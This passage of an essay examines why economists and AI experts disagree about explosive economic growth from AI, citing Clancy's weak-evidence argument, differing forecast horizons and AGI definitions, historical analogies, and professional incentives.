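Matt Clancy, the economist who debated Besiroglu in 2023, offers a different explanation for why neither side persuades the other. In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), he argues that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people stay close to the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI.

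Updating a probability means multiplying the odds by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a sceptic gives explosive growth a 5 percent chance, an AI researcher gives it 25 percent, and both accept the same new evidence.

| Evidence is likelier if growth will explode by a factor of | Sceptic | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 5% | 25% |
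| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 51% | 87% |
| 100 | 84% | 97% |

Two reasonable people can agree on how much weight a piece of weak evidence deserves and still reach very different conclusions. Their conclusions will be close only when the evidence is very strong, and nobody has evidence that strong about an economy run by machines. Clancy's example of weak evidence is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth either becomes explosive or stays ordinary depending on the assumptions.

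Under the trespassing explanation, someone in the other field has the missing knowledge. If Clancy is right, nobody has it, so sharing what each side knows will not help much.

Clancy's account explains why forecasters still disagreed after months of organised debate, and why two researchers on the same team or two economists using the same model can still disagree. It explains disputes about particular inputs less well, because some of those come from gaps in knowledge that someone can fill. Arnon doubled Acemoglu's estimate of exposure by going back to what the raters' categories meant, and a better cost study for language models could settle much of the argument over the 23 percent.

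Missing knowledge also doesn't explain why superforecasters became more sceptical of explosive growth during the 2022 tournament while AI experts' views didn't change. If both groups had judged the arguments in the same way, their forecasts should have moved in the same direction.

Clancy admits that the argument is close to circular if a strong argument just means one that changes minds. But it can be tested. The two sides should converge quickly if growth reaches 8 or 10 percent for several years, or if AI does most office work and growth stays at 2 percent. If they don't, stubbornness or self-interest would explain the disagreement better than weak evidence.

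### Different dates

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different periods. Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years, Jones's article covers 25 to 30, and Davidson's probability estimates extend to 2100. An economy could grow by 2 percent a year until 2036 and by 30 percent a year in the 2050s without contradicting a low forecast for this decade.

Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) summarises an interview in which Erdil and Besiroglu take explosive growth seriously but expect the most important advances in AI to come in 2045 or later. For the next ten years, they may expect growth similar to what economists expect, although someone who knows only their growth models would place them at the opposite end of the debate.

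In July 2026, Acemoglu signed an open letter alongside technology executives such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to Fortune, the letter calls for more research and for safeguards before AI drives a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". This may be consistent with his low growth forecast, because the transformation could come after the period the forecast covers, or much of it might not show up as growth.

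But economists and AI experts in the survey gave different growth forecasts even for the same period, the late 2040s. Forecasts for roughly the next century also differ. According to *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Alma Mater's report on a seminar with Besiroglu, leading growth economists expect growth of about 2 percent a year for the next hundred years, and most are 90 percent confident that the rate will be between 1 and 4 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 25 percent chance of growth above 15 percent in at least one year before 2100.

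### Different meanings of AGI

Definitions of AGI also vary, mainly over whether it includes physical work. Amodei describes a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, and the Anthropic paper covers only cognitive work. In his article, Jones asks what happens if AI and advanced robots can do every human task at the same cost as a person or less.

This difference accounts for much of the gap between Korinek and Suh's 18 percent, which assumes full automation, and forecasts about software alone. Physical work remains a bottleneck for AI that can do only cognitive work.

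Missing knowledge explains the survey results less well. All respondents read the same description of rapid AI progress, which included robots, yet economists and AI experts still disagreed about growth.

### Past technologies or past accelerations

Economists usually compare AI with electricity and computers, while people who expect explosive growth compare it with the invention of farming and the industrial revolution. At the seminar, Besiroglu said that economists trust the steady growth since the Second World War, while technologists look at thousands of years of accelerating growth.

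In an essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Diane Coyle illustrates the economists' comparison using the example of a monk copying books by hand in 1450. If he had seen a printing press, he might have predicted that printing would become the main driver of growth. Coyle notes that printing changed Europe profoundly but no longer drives growth.

Jones adds that new ideas in any one field get harder to find. AI could therefore be as important as electricity and still only keep growth at its usual rate.

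Coey questions whether long records are the right guide. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades of data, whereas AI optimists think the last three to five years contain information that should change the model, a disagreement that more data from before 2020 won't settle.

What people compare AI with seems to predict their growth forecasts better than their profession does. Andrej Karpathy, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who compare AI with earlier technologies, and they expect gradual change. Robin Hanson is an economist whose model, like Besiroglu's, lets machines take over most human work, and it produces explosive growth. But people may pick the comparison that suits what they already believe, so their choice could be a result of the disagreement and not its cause.

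Missing knowledge can't explain why Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times Acemoglu's, since all three economists treat AI as another general-purpose technology. It also doesn't explain why forecasters who all take explosive growth seriously disagree by decades about when it would happen.

### Incentives on both sides

AI companies and their investors gain when people believe in very high growth. Critics have incentives too. May says in *Why smart people make weak arguments* that AI threatens the livelihoods of many intellectuals and creative workers, which leads some of them to accept poor arguments against it. The economics profession values cautious models that fit existing data, so an economist who wrongly predicts 30 percent growth may look more foolish than one who wrongly predicts 2 percent.

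Incentives may explain why company leaders talk about the most dramatic scenario, as Clark did with the $44 trillion. They explain private beliefs less well, since Google pays Imas, who argues against double-digit growth.

Superforecasters are the best check on whether professional incentives explain economists' low forecasts, because they build their reputations on accuracy and most have no stake in either profession. In the survey, their growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress was closer to the economists' than to the AI experts'. This suggests that incentives are not the main explanation. The forecasts could still be wrong, since superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have.
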